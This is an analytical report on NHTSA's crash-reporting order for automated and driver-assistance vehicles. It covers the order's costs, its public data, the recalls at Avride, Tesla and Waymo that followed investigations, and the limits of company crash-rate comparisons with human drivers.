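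The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade association whose members include carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles, points out that the cost of a minor bump to a vehicle with ADS sensors could easily exceed that threshold. Two fleets could therefore have identical bumps, and only the one with a sensor in the bumper would have to report. Because companies estimate the damage themselves, the 2025 version also restored a little of the discretion that the definition of notice had removed.

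NHTSA added the threshold to filter out crashes in which another driver hits a stationary vehicle. This is reasonable when the robotaxi was waiting at a red light, since investigators would learn little about its software from the crash. But the threshold also applies when the robotaxi had stopped for no reason in a lane of moving traffic. NHTSA accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the vehicle is stationary, and relies on reports of the more severe cases, complaints and news stories to identify when this happens.

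Leaving out the Level 2 crash is harder to justify. A car that leaves the road while software is steering is an obvious candidate for a defect investigation, and whether its air bags deploy depends largely on the force and angle of the impact. NHTSA wrote in May 2026 that it had focused on the types of report that had most informed its investigations. It gave no breakdown by type, so outsiders cannot tell how often reports of Level 2 tow-aways were useful.

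### What the order costs

To renew its approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, NHTSA had to estimate the work involved. It expects 9,574 reports a year, made up of 3,704 first reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on ADS crashes and 445 updates. It allows two hours per report, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and an information systems manager. The total is 19,208 hours, or about $2.4 million in labour.

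The previous estimate was 31,319 hours, so the saving is 12,111 hours, although one passage in NHTSA's filing puts it at 30,220.5. The notice accompanying the form says the form takes about 30 minutes to complete, a quarter of the time in the estimate.

A crash report costs $252.58, while NHTSA estimates that a self-assessment costs $70,596, about 280 times as much. The two documents differ greatly in size, and the order costs the industry more in total because companies file thousands of crash reports and only about four self-assessments a year. But each crash report gives NHTSA the vehicle, month, road surface and sequence of events for a particular crash.

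The agency's own workload differs even more. It expects to spend 6,582 hours a year screening crash reports, at a cost of $707,828, compared with four hours for the self-assessments. It assumes that three-quarters of the crash reports need 15 minutes each and the rest two hours each.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues that NHTSA's two-hour figure covers only the reports a carmaker files, when the carmaker has to check every crash it hears of to find out whether it must report it. Early accounts are often ambiguous, so staff have to keep checking whether new information makes a crash reportable. To indicate the volume, the Alliance cites an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year under the early-warning rules from 2018 to 2022. It expects the work to grow with the number of cars that have Level 2 systems. By its figures, these features were in just over a quarter of vehicles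 from the 2021 model year, and one common combination was available in roughly half of those from 2025.

NHTSA replied that many reports are straightforward, that two hours is an average, and that companies become more efficient with experience. This does not answer the point about screening. If checking each of the 18,000 claims took an extra half hour, which is only a guess, carmakers would spend 9,000 hours on it, nearly one and a half times NHTSA's whole estimate. Many of those claims involve cars without Level 2 systems, and staff could probably rule those claims out faster. But the order defines notice more broadly than the early-warning rules do, so there may be more than 18,000 claims to check.

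Even so, the sums are small for carmakers. NHTSA estimates that all Level 2 reports and updates cost about $1.02 million a year. If the true cost were ten times as high, it would be about 65 cents for each of the 15.7 million vehicles Americans bought in the 2025 model year, by the Alliance's count. The cost could matter more to a small robotaxi developer that sells no cars, though NHTSA expects companies with small fleets to have fewer crashes to report.

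The Alliance also objects that nobody has shown the safety benefit justifies the burden. It wants NHTSA to drop Level 2 from the order entirely, arguing that the driver remains in control and that the agency would still have early-warning reports and owners' complaints. NHTSA refused, saying that Level 2 reports had already informed numerous investigations. The early-warning reports are also a poor substitute because they still do not identify which cars have automation.

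The Alliance proposed shortening the engagement window to five seconds, in line with European practice. At 60 miles per hour, a vehicle travels 440 feet in five seconds, compared with half a mile in 30. NHTSA kept 30 seconds, partly because a change would make it harder to compare new reports with old ones. That argument is weaker because the 2025 amendment had already changed which crashes companies report. The Alliance also asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, and NHTSA replied that companies can file early to avoid a weekend.

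Other commenters wanted to keep the order or extend it. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's safety work. Some of the 14 comments included requests for more reporting, including of near misses and fleet mileage. NHTSA rejected these requests too, mostly because of the added burden, and left the order as it was.

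### The renewal and the planned rule

The current order expires on April 24, 2028, three years after NHTSA issued it. OMB separately approves the collection of information under the order, and last did so on March 6, 2023, also for three years. On March 4, 2026, NHTSA announced that it would seek to extend a "currently approved" collection. By May 26 the agency was asking to reinstate a "previously approved" one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between.

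The lapse could matter because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB number. A company that missed a deadline during the gap might have had a defence against a fine. NHTSA nevertheless kept publishing crash data, with reports up to May 15.

A permanent rule would remove the need to reissue the order every few years. NHTSA has planned one under the identifier RIN 2127-AM63. While the 2023 version of the order was in force, the law firm Honigman wrote in *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* that it expected a proposal that November. The plan was still on the federal agenda for spring 2025, and Sidley noted that the proposal might also widen what companies have to report. By then NHTSA had issued the third amendment, which extended the order from April 2026 to April 2028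 and made the rule less urgent.

The Alliance would also prefer a rule to an order. It argues that NHTSA should put a reporting regime that will soon cover most new cars through public notice and comment rather than impose it unilaterally. This is probably its best argument, since NHTSA first issued the order as an emergency measure and has now renewed it for a third term. In May 2026 the agency said that it was still planning the rule and would reconsider the 30-second window as part of it, but gave no date. As of early December 2026, neither an OMB decision on the renewal nor a proposed rule was publicly known, and the April 2025 version of the order was still the latest.

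## What the crash reports led to

In May 2026, NHTSA called the crash reports that companies file under the order a primary source of information about possible defects in driving automation. By then it had reviewed thousands of them. Because it publishes most of their contents, along with its investigation and recall documents, outsiders can sometimes trace a recall to the crashes that prompted it.

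### The public dataset

NHTSA updates the data monthly in three files: one for ADS crashes, one for Level 2 crashes, and one for crashes where the company did not report which kind of system was engaged. Reports filed before June 16, 2025 are in an archive.

*Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns* (Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman, 2025) used the July 2024 version of the file, which had 137 columns. The columns cover the company, vehicle, place, weather, light, type of road, speed before the crash, worst injury and air bags, and end with a written narrative. One column records how the company first learned of the crash, for example from the vehicle's own data, a complaint or the police.

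Each row is a version of a report, so there are more rows than crashes. An update adds a row, and until 2025 two or three companies often had to report the same crash. NHTSA assigns an identifier to link such reports. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which compares ADS crashes with those of human drivers, found that the identifier had linked 149 groups of reports from the robotaxi company Cruise and its parent GM, and 139 from Waymo and its partner Transdev. Anyone who didn't link the reports would count hundreds of crashes twice.

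After merging duplicates, the study counted 2,668 ADS incidents from 2021 to August 2026, with only five duplicate pairs missed. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), by an NHTSA employee, reported 1,493 unique crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The two counts may not use the same criteria, but they suggest that more than 1,000 crashes happened in the 14 months after June 2025. The number of robotaxis on the road also grew, so the increase in crashes does not show that they became more dangerous.

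The best guide to the number of reported Level 2 crashes is NHTSA's estimate of 3,704 first reports a year. In May 2026, the agency described that estimate as consistent with what it had received under the 2025 rules. The figure excludes updates, but it may occasionally count a crash twice because two companies reported it.

Waymo files by far the most ADS reports. Torque News, a car news site, counted 825 incidents, possibly including duplicates, of which Waymo reported 697, Avride 41, Zoox 32 and Tesla 18. The count is undated but seems to be from before the summer of 2026, because Tesla's total had reached 43 by September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, gives the later figure.

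Tesla files the most Level 2 reports. Palit and colleagues found that it also filed the most reports across both kinds of system up to July 2024. Using NHTSA's data, Motorhead counted 950 Tesla Level 2 crashes with an air bag deployment between January and September 2026. At that pace, these crashes alone would make up about a third of the Level 2 reports NHTSA expects in a year. But Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if the owner calls. NHTSA warns that better data collection can make a company's record look worse.

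Most ADS crashes in the files provide little evidence of how well the software drives. In Wiacek's analysis, the vehicle was stationary in about 60 percent of the crashes with the ADS engaged. In 97 percent of rear-end crashes, the other driver ran into the automated vehicle. In another 191 crashes, someone backed into it.

IIHS had to discard most of the records before it could compare Level 4 vehicles with human drivers. It excluded 25 percent of the unique records because the event was not on a public road, a human was driving, or there was no crash. It then excluded 78 percent of the rest because the crashes were milder than those people normally report to the police, which left about one record in six.

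Companies also fill in the driver field differently. For a vehicle with nobody at the wheel, Waymo enters "None", while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "None" misses Cruise's crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* counts either 456 or 576 driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024, depending on the definition. Motorhead found five Tesla crashes in which a remote employee was steering the robotaxi. In two of them, Tesla disclosed this only in the narrative, not in the driver field, so an analyst looking for defects still has to read the narratives.

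### Avride: from 16 crashes to a recall

Avride began offering rides to the public in Dallas through the Uber app on December 3, 2025, with a human operator in the driver's seat of each car. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into the company's ADS.

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the document that opened the investigation, lists "SGO 2021-01 crash reports" as what prompted it. It attributes all 16 known crashes to reports filed under the order and lists none from any other source, including early-warning reports. (The document lists 18 report numbers, but three of them are versions of the same report.) One crash involved an alleged minor injury, and the rest caused only property damage.

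NHTSA also reviewed video of each crash. It saw cars change lanes into vehicles beside them, fail to slow for vehicles ahead, and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. The agency wrote that this might show "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

Some of the sixteen minor crashes were of an unusual type. In four years, across all companies, Wiacek's team found only 18 sideswipe crashes in which an automated car or other light vehicle struck a vehicle travelling in the same direction, and in half of those the ADS was no longer engaged at impact. Several such crashes from one fleet of about 200 cars would stand out, even among thousands of reports.

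The $1,000 damage threshold would not have hidden these sideswipes, because it does not apply when the company's own car did the hitting.

Avride's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), gives the dates of each step:

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| January 5 to March 26 | Avride releases three software updates that restrict lane changes and similar manoeuvres |
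| April 27 | The last of the three reaches every affected vehicle |
| May 6 | NHTSA opens the investigation |
| June 26 | NHTSA asks Avride for detailed information |
| August 7 | Avride responds |
| August 13 | Avride's safety board decides to report a defect |
| August 19 | Avride files a recall covering 223 vehicles |
| August 31 | Target date for installing a further update, which warns the operator of a possible collision |

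The recall came 105 days after NHTSA opened its investigation, which is quick for a process that usually takes 4 to 18 months. But Avride had finished the main repair nine days before the investigation began. The three updates limited the car's sideways movements and stopped it from changing lanes when it detected a possible conflict. The only change to the vehicles after the investigation opened was the additional warning, which helps the human operator but does not alter how the software drives.

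Avride's engineers knew about the crashes and were already working on them, so it would be wrong to say that the investigation made the company fix its lane changes. The duty to report may have added some urgency, since Avride knew that NHTSA would read every report, but this can't be measured from the documents.

The investigation led Avride to treat the problem as a safety defect. After NHTSA's request, the company reviewed the crashes together, along with its records of near misses and ADS disengagements. NHTSA does not collect reports of near misses under the order, but in this case the crash reports gave it a reason to ask about them. Within a week of responding, Avride decided that the earlier software had warranted a recall. By then it had been running the repaired software for more than three months without filing a recall. This suggests that the duty to report defects would not have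 produced a public record by itself, at least not soon. It does not prove that Avride broke the law, because the duty depends on the company's own good-faith judgement.

The records are inconsistent on two points. Avride wrote that NHTSA had cited 21 incidents, five more than the opening document lists. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), describes the faulty software as any version before the first of the three updates. Avride's description covers all versions before July 14, and is probably more accurate because Avride needed all three updates to resolve the problem.

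The recall also covers only part of what NHTSA saw in the videos. It deals with cars that moved sideways into other traffic but does not mention cars that failed to slow for a vehicle ahead or hit objects partly blocking the lane.

It is uncertain whether the repair worked. Avride responded to the investigation by saying that its incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage, according to The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. That may well be true, but the crash data don't include the fleet mileage needed to check it. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA safety records*, a tracker built on the public files, lists at least eight Avride crashes in June 2026, after the three updates had reached the whole fleet. All happened at 21 miles per hour or less with the ADS engaged. The list does not show whether any involved a lane change.

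### Tesla Autopilot: an investigation with older roots

In August 2021, about six weeks after issuing the order, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 driver assistance system, hit stationary emergency vehicles. The crashes went back to 2018, and most happened before the order required anyone to report such crashes.

The Boston television station WHDH reported in June 2022 that NHTSA had just expanded the investigation and that it could end in a recall. In December 2023, 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled about two million vehicles and sent them a software update that made alerts more prominent and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention.

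Crash investigators had identified this weakness well before the recall. According to WHDH, the National Transportation Safety Board had investigated fatal Autopilot crashes and asked Tesla for better technology to detect when drivers were not engaged and alert them. Police and the press also tend to learn of fatal crashes, and of crashes involving fire engines, without the carmaker reporting them. In this case, mandatory reports probably gave NHTSA more crashes to analyse and a better idea of how common the pattern was, but NHTSA did not first learn of the problem from them.

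The reports may have been more useful after the recall. In April 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a review of the remedy, partly because cars with the new software had also crashed. To judge a repair, an agency needs a steady supply of reports on crashes involving repaired cars, which news coverage cannot reliably provide.

Journalists search the same files for unpublicised crashes. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported in November on three more deaths in crashes where Tesla's filings recorded its driver assistance as engaged. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is Tesla's more advanced Level 2 system.

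### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo robotaxi driving around a school bus that had stopped with its lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA opened an investigation that October. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing and news reports, Waymo finished updating its software on November 17 and filed a recall on December 10, about two months after the investigation opened.

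None of this began with a crash report. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. The order requires a report only when there is a physical impact, so a robotaxi could repeatedly pass stopped school buses without its operator having anything to report. NHTSA might receive its first report only after a car had hit a child.

The update does not seem to have solved the problem. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. It had found that most of the school bus incidents identified in its earlier investigation happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny also reports Waymo's response that it has received no citations since March. The review has not yet reached a finding. If the fix did fail, the failure lasted almost a year, and crash reports could not have revealed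 it.

Of the three companies, only Waymo has a self-assessment on NHTSA's index to compare with the later failure. The guidance's element on traffic law includes stopping for school buses, but nothing in the guidance covers how often a vehicle breaks a particular rule. The test mileage in Waymo's 2020 self-assessment does not show how its cars would behave around a school bus.

### Would NHTSA have found out anyway?

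The case that the order made a difference is strongest for Avride. NHTSA had no other source for any of the 16 crashes, and another source seems unlikely to have emerged. Owners of ordinary cars can complain to the agency, but Avride owns all of its vehicles. Passengers and other drivers can complain too, but after a minor crash they are more likely to call an insurer. Local reporters might have covered one of the crashes, but to see a pattern they would have had to connect small collisions across two cities over several months. The early-warning reports would not have been a substitute either, since they do not show whether automation was engaged.

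For Tesla and Waymo, other sources were enough to start an investigation. The Tesla crashes were serious and involved emergency crews, and anyone with a phone could film a robotaxi passing a school bus. Either kind of event was alarming on its own, without statistics. The order seems most useful when each crash is too minor to make news and the pattern appears only when someone reads the reports together.

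Relying on companies to report their own defects looks like a weak substitute for crash reports. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after finishing its software fix, and Avride filed 114 days after finishing its main fix. Both filed only after NHTSA had begun investigating. A company that controls its whole fleet can install a software fix overnight and decide later, or never, whether the old version was legally defective. Without an outside source of information, a regulator might not learn that anything had needed fixing.

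Three cases are too few to show how often this happens, and all three began with an investigation, so they leave out companies that found a defect and reported it without being asked. NHTSA has not named the "numerous" investigations it credits to Level 2 reports or explained what the reports contributed. The documents it publishes when it opens an investigation include a line for what prompted it. Tallying that entry for every investigation of driving automation since 2021 would show how many began with the order's reports and how many began with a complaint, a video or a news story.

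Filing the 16 Avride reports cost only about $4,000, at NHTSA's estimate of about $250 each. The full cost of finding such a pattern is higher, because companies must also file, and NHTSA must also screen, thousands of reports about robotaxis that were hit while stationary.

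## What crash reports leave out, and what companies publish instead

NHTSA could spot the pattern in Avride's 16 crashes without knowing how far the cars had driven. Passengers, insurers and city officials usually want to know whether one fleet crashes more often than another, or more often than human drivers do. Crash reports alone are not enough to work this out, because the comparison also depends on how far each fleet has driven. The reports also leave out some dangerous driving.

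### Crashes without miles

In this invented example of three robotaxi companies, NHTSA's files would give a reader only the crash counts:

| Company | Crashes reported | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles | 95% range for the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 million | 2.0 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| B | 15 | 3 million | 5.0 | 2.8 to 8.2 |
| C | 3 | 0.6 million | 5.0 | 1.0 to 14.6 |

Company A has the most crashes but the lowest crash rate. The last column shows which underlying rates fit each company's count, assuming that crashes happen independently. Company B is clearly worse than A. Company C has the same observed rate as B, but with only three crashes, its underlying rate could be lower than A's or seven times as high. With mileage, readers can also tell when a record is too short to judge.

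Even with the mileage, readers can easily compare a robotaxi fleet with the wrong human rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles driven, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles that crash, so its rate should be compared with the human rate for crashed vehicles. Waymo puts the human rates for the United States in 2022 at 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles has a lower rate than human drivers, but would look worse than them if compared with the 1.9 figure.

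*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 automated-vehicle incidents per million miles with about 2.1 crashes per million miles for human drivers. The human figure counts crashes rather than crashed vehicles. As the paper acknowledges, its automated-vehicle incidents include near misses and come from several jurisdictions, while its mileage covers only California.

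*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which does not require mileage, so the method works for every company that files reports. If the rate of one type falls by a larger percentage than the overall crash rate, that type makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. However, the mix would be the same if a company had twice as many crashes of every type.

### Crashes that companies miss, and details they withhold

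A company has to report a crash only once it has notice of it, which can take weeks. The two fatal crashes that the National Transportation Safety Board reported on in March 2026 involved Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. As Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a social media post. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the Board's investigators contacted it. Ford had a programme that collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but it had not designed the programme to transmit crash data.

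Gaps like these distort comparisons. Suppose two carmakers' Level 2 systems each have 100 reportable crashes over the same distance. One carmaker gets automatic alerts and learns of 90, while the other relies on customers to report crashes and learns of 30. Even with perfect mileage data, the first carmaker's system would look three times as dangerous. Requiring companies to report mileage would therefore help more in comparing robotaxi fleets, whose operators monitor them closely, than in comparing Level 2 cars.

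Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any manufacturer that can receive data from its vehicles, or monitor their performance, to look for crashes and report them. Manufacturers would then no longer gain an advantage by not looking. But NHTSA would have to define these capabilities broadly, or a company in Ford's position could argue that its system was never able to detect a crash.

A company may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields of a crash report from the public: the software version, the narrative, and whether the vehicle was inside its ODD. In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3s stopped in live freeway lanes, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles ran into them, and both Tesla drivers died. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that Tesla's reports show driver assistance engaged and a speed of zero, but Tesla withheld all three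 fields in both filings. Outsiders cannot tell whether the software or the drivers stopped the cars, or why.

It is unclear how often companies withhold crash details. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two senators wrote that Tesla is the only company that regularly withholds them as confidential. *Rise of the machines*, the insurers' study of Level 4 vehicles (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), found some redaction in nearly all the narratives and a few that companies had redacted entirely. Both could be true if other companies mostly remove small details, such as personal information, but the study doesn't break redactions down by company.

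NHTSA can read the redacted text, so redaction mainly affects everyone else. *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA's reply to public comments on the order, states that federal law bars the agency from releasing confidential material to third parties, including state governments. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection, but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential.

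### Danger without a crash

In July 2026, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to automated vehicle developers about a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), NHTSA had documented vehicles that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", and in the letter he rejected the excuse that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". He told developers to put their resources into fixing the problem and announced meetings with them by the end of the month.

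The letter did not name any company or incident. As in the Waymo school bus cases, if a robotaxi delays an ambulance without hitting anything, the order does not require its operator to report it, even if the delay harms the patient.

NHTSA is also considering a petition that alleges Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The agency began its evaluation on October 9, 2026. It estimates that there are about 1,000 of these robotaxis, and it lists one complaint, three social media reports and no crashes. It has not decided whether to grant the petition, and the allegation remains unproven. Tesla could probably settle the question from its own records of where the cars were and how fast they were going, but the order doesn't require it to check.

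NHTSA objected to collecting reports of near misses because of the burden on industry, but near misses are also hard to define. Someone has to decide how close a miss must be, and a cautious system that brakes early might log more of them than a careless one. Traffic violations are easier to define because they depend on whether a car did a specific thing, such as pass a stopped school bus. A duty to report a short list of violations would have covered the Waymo school bus incidents and the alleged speeding.

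### How many miles without a death?

A fleet would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show that it was safer than human drivers, a figure that comes from a short calculation.

Let *r* be the human death rate per mile and *m* the number of miles that a fleet has driven. If the fleet were exactly as dangerous as people, it would average *r* × *m* deaths over that distance. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rm*). To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the fleet is safer, that chance must be no more than 5 percent:

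e^(−*rm*) ≤ 0.05, so *m* ≥ ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3.0 / *r*

The fleet must drive without a death over the distance in which human drivers would average three. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, that distance is 272 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 between 1.1 and 1.4, and at 1.4 the distance falls to 214 million miles.

The national rate is a poor match for robotaxis, since it includes rural roads and freeways. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 vehicle involvements in fatal crashes over about 222 billion human miles, on surface streets in the urban areas where Waymo operated. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles. The figure is higher partly because a fatal collision between two cars counts once for each car, which is the right way to count for a fleet. The same method gives the distance needed if the fleet has already had a fatal crash:

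| Fatal events so far | Number expected at the human rate | Miles needed at 1.1 per 100 million | Miles needed at 2.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 572 million | 286 million |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Human drivers in cities would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance, so zero or one would already be good evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. But Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not publish a separate rate for deaths. It may be using a stricter test or a lower estimate of the human rate, or its vehicles may have been in a few fatal crashes, regardless of fault.

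### Early warning and comparison

NHTSA refused to collect fleet mileage partly because of the burden on companies. It also said that mileage would change the order's focus. The agency called the order "an early-warning mechanism" for safety defects and said it was not designed to support "comparison scorecards". NHTSA can ask for mileage when it investigates a company.

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction more generally in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. Data can be accurate and useful for surveillance, which means detecting events that need attention, and still be invalid for comparing systems. A comparison can fail because the recorded event is a poor measure of safety, as when most of the crashes a company counts are bumps from behind. It can also fail because the systems had unequal exposure, drove in different conditions, or had different means of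 detecting crashes. Lin and colleagues want anyone who compares systems to state in advance how they have dealt with each of these problems.

On this account, NHTSA is right that its crash files shouldn't be used to rate companies, but an early-warning system still needs mileage data. If a company's monthly crashes double after a software update, NHTSA needs to know whether the company's mileage doubled too. NHTSA can ask for mileage during an investigation, but that doesn't help it much in deciding whether to open one.

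Reporting mileage need not take much work. NHTSA expects reports from 67 companies with an ADS. If each also filed a monthly mileage table, and each table took as long as a crash report, this would add about 1,600 hours a year, or 8 percent of the hours NHTSA estimates for the whole order. Level 2 mileage might take more work to report, because some carmakers may not record when drivers use the system.

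Teoh and colleagues ask for mileage by month, location and type of operation, including whether a human was supervising. They also want one complete record per crash, standard codes for damage, and a ban on blanking out whole narratives. Their own study shows the need for these changes, because they had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents and then read the narratives to decide which to keep. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow.

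In their comments, the Texas and Virginia transport departments also raised problems with what companies must report and what the public can see or verify. NHTSA offered to consider better ways of presenting the data, but said research was not the order's main purpose.

### How Waymo compares itself with human drivers

Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage and a comparison of its crash rate with that of human drivers. For its own rate, it counts the crashes it has reported to NHTSA in which the vehicle had no human driver and made contact with something, excluding those in which the vehicle was properly parked.

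To calculate crash rates for human drivers, Waymo uses police crash records and public mileage estimates from the counties where it operates, including only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. People don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. It doesn't adjust the rates for air bag deployments or serious injuries because it has no good estimate of underreporting for them.

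Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive within each county. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 percent of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is the rate for human drivers with the same mix of streets, which is 4.8. The adjustment makes Waymo look better in this example, but omitting it would penalize the company for driving more on streets where crashes are more common.

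The latest results cover the 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Air bag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

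Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human injury rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74 percent lower. The air bag result is just as strong and needs no correction. Air bags also deploy whether or not anyone is in the robotaxi, so empty cars cannot explain that result.

Other objections are harder to settle. Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because public mileage data don't record it. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver, only that it improves on current traffic. The average also includes people driving old cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises some evidence on car age from insurance claims. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general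 and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest vehicles.

Outsiders can repeat most of the work using four files that Waymo offers for download. These contain its miles by location, the NHTSA report numbers of the crashes it counted, its comparisons with the human rates, and the geographic data behind the street adjustment. A researcher can look up each crash in NHTSA's files and check whether Waymo put it in the right category, but can't use any of these files to confirm that Waymo drove the miles it reports. Waymo's release notes, Waymo (2025), record changes to the website and the data, including a decision in June 2025 to focus the site on the most severe outcomes.

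Teoh and colleagues made their own selection from the mandatory reports. For 2021 to 2024, they found 64 driverless Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, over about 50 million miles. That rate was 68 percent below the human rate, with a 95 percent interval of 60 to 75 percent. The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses agree less on the human crash rate. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Their benchmark does not correct for unreported crashes or for the choice of streets, and it covers Oakland and other surrounding places. They also counted fewer of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's injury crash rate is lower than the human benchmark in both analyses, by 90 percent in its own and 76 percent in theirs. But the two benchmarks, both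 careful, differ fivefold, which is a reason not to take any single percentage too literally.

### Tesla's figures for driver assistance

Tesla publishes crash rates for its Level 2 system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Electrek reports that the company's figures are one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the system on and one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. By those figures, driving with the system on would be eight times safer. The 5.3 million figure comes from 830 major collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

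The main problem here is the comparison, not the mileage, since 4.4 billion miles is far more than Waymo has driven. Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026) describes a Reuters investigation in which researchers found that Tesla counted its own crashes only if an air bag deployed, but used a human crash rate that includes much milder ones. Koopman's *New Tesla FSD safety data* points out that Tesla also compared its cars with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that Reuters found a threefold exaggeration. Dividing by three would leave Tesla's system less than three times as safe as the average driver, which would still be impressive if nothing else were wrong.

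But a human supervises the system, so its crash rate measures the driver and the software together. Drivers also choose when to switch it on, and may prefer to use it on easy roads. Tesla publishes a comparison with its own cars driven manually, which accounts for the age of the cars but not for the choice of roads.

Tesla's earlier statistics had a different weakness. *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates* (Goodall, 2024) found that in January 2023 Tesla changed several years of published figures for Autopilot, its older system. Tesla had given separate crash rates for manual driving with and without active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. It then combined them into one rate, which should have fallen between the two.

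For the first quarter of 2020, the separate rates were 44.1 crashes per 100 million miles with the features and 64.1 without, and the new combined rate was 61.3. If *w* is the share of miles driven with the features on, then 44.1*w* + 64.1(1 − *w*) = 61.3, which gives *w* = 0.14. So Tesla drivers would have had to switch the features off for 86 percent of their manual miles, which is very unlikely because emergency braking comes on by default at the start of every drive. In 8 of the 11 quarters that Goodall could test, the combined rate was higher than both of the rates it replaced.

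Tesla's revision of its crash figures made Autopilot look better. For the first quarter of 2021, manual driving with safety features had twice Autopilot's crash rate in the old figures, while manual driving as a whole had 4.7 times Autopilot's rate in the new ones. Tesla said it had removed duplicates and crashes that did not meet its threshold, which may explain part of the change. Goodall considered other ways of classifying the crashes, and the possibility that Tesla left some out, but could not tell which explanation was right without the underlying data.

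Tesla has also presented evidence to European regulators. Its *Article 39* page describes 793,000 test miles in eight European countries with no collisions due to the system's performance. At the rate Tesla gives for the average American driver, a driver would have 1.2 major collisions over that distance on average, and about a 30 percent chance of having none. The result is therefore weak evidence about major collisions, and it also depends on who decided what caused each collision.

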